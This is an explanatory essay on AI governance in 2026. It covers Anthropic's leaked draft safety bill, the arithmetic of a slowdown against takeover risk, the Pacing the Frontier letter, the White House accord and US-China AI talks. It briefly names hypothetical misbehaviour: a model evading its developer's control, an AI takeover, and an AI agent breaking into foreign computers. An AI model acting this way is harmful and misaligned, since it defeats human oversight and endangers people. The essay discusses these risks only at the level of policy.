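The fear that incumbents will write rules to suit themselves gained some support in October, when Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Companies could pay their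 own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results, and the bill would override some state laws.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Public criticism seems to have improved a weak rule that Anthropic had proposed for itself, which would not happen in a secret race.

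A slowdown also delays medicines and other benefits. Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has about a 22 percent chance of dying during a ten-year wait. If launching now carried a 45 percent risk of killing everyone, the wait would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it cut that risk below about 29 percent. Greenblatt guessed that the risk of an AI takeover was 45 percent in a world like today's and 7 percent in one with a ten-year international slowdown. A takeover might not kill everyone, but 7 percent is far enough below 29 percent to leave some room for error.

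A slowdown may also do less harm than this calculation suggests, because people would benefit from AI while it lasted. In Plan A, AIs below the ceiling cure diseases in the 2030s. A halt at today's level would do more harm than Plan A, although people could still find new uses for existing models.

### What companies and governments have agreed to

Many of the people building AI want the option of a slowdown. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI development.

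The signatories ask for the means to slow down but don't commit anyone to using them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs his own AI company, comments that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The signatures are still evidence that not everyone developing the most advanced AI wants to go as fast as possible. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that no actor is willing to stop alone.

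President Trump rejects a slowdown. InfoCom reports that he argues for milder rules, warning that China could catch up and that strict rules could slow American progress. But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company backing out could endanger the public.

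Congress may be more open to binding rules after January 2027, when the Democrats take control of it, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some opponents want stricter rules. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), from Common Dreams, reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar says people must ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". An American ban would remove the most dangerous American projects, but without a matching Chinese commitment it would be fully exposed to the racers' objection that slowing down alone lets China get ahead.

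China's public position is more open to cooperation than advocates of racing tend to assume. Trump and Xi Jinping first agreed to hold government talks on AI in Beijing in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These statements are weak evidence that China would accept inspections, because they required no concessions and its state media have attacked Amodei's plan.

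The incident channel falls far short of a slowdown. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

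On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the US and China had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Sputnik doesn't mention any results from the November round. Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that in September Amodei proposed that global talks also consider a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In Sputnik's account, Bessent didn't mention any limit on how fast either country may develop AI.
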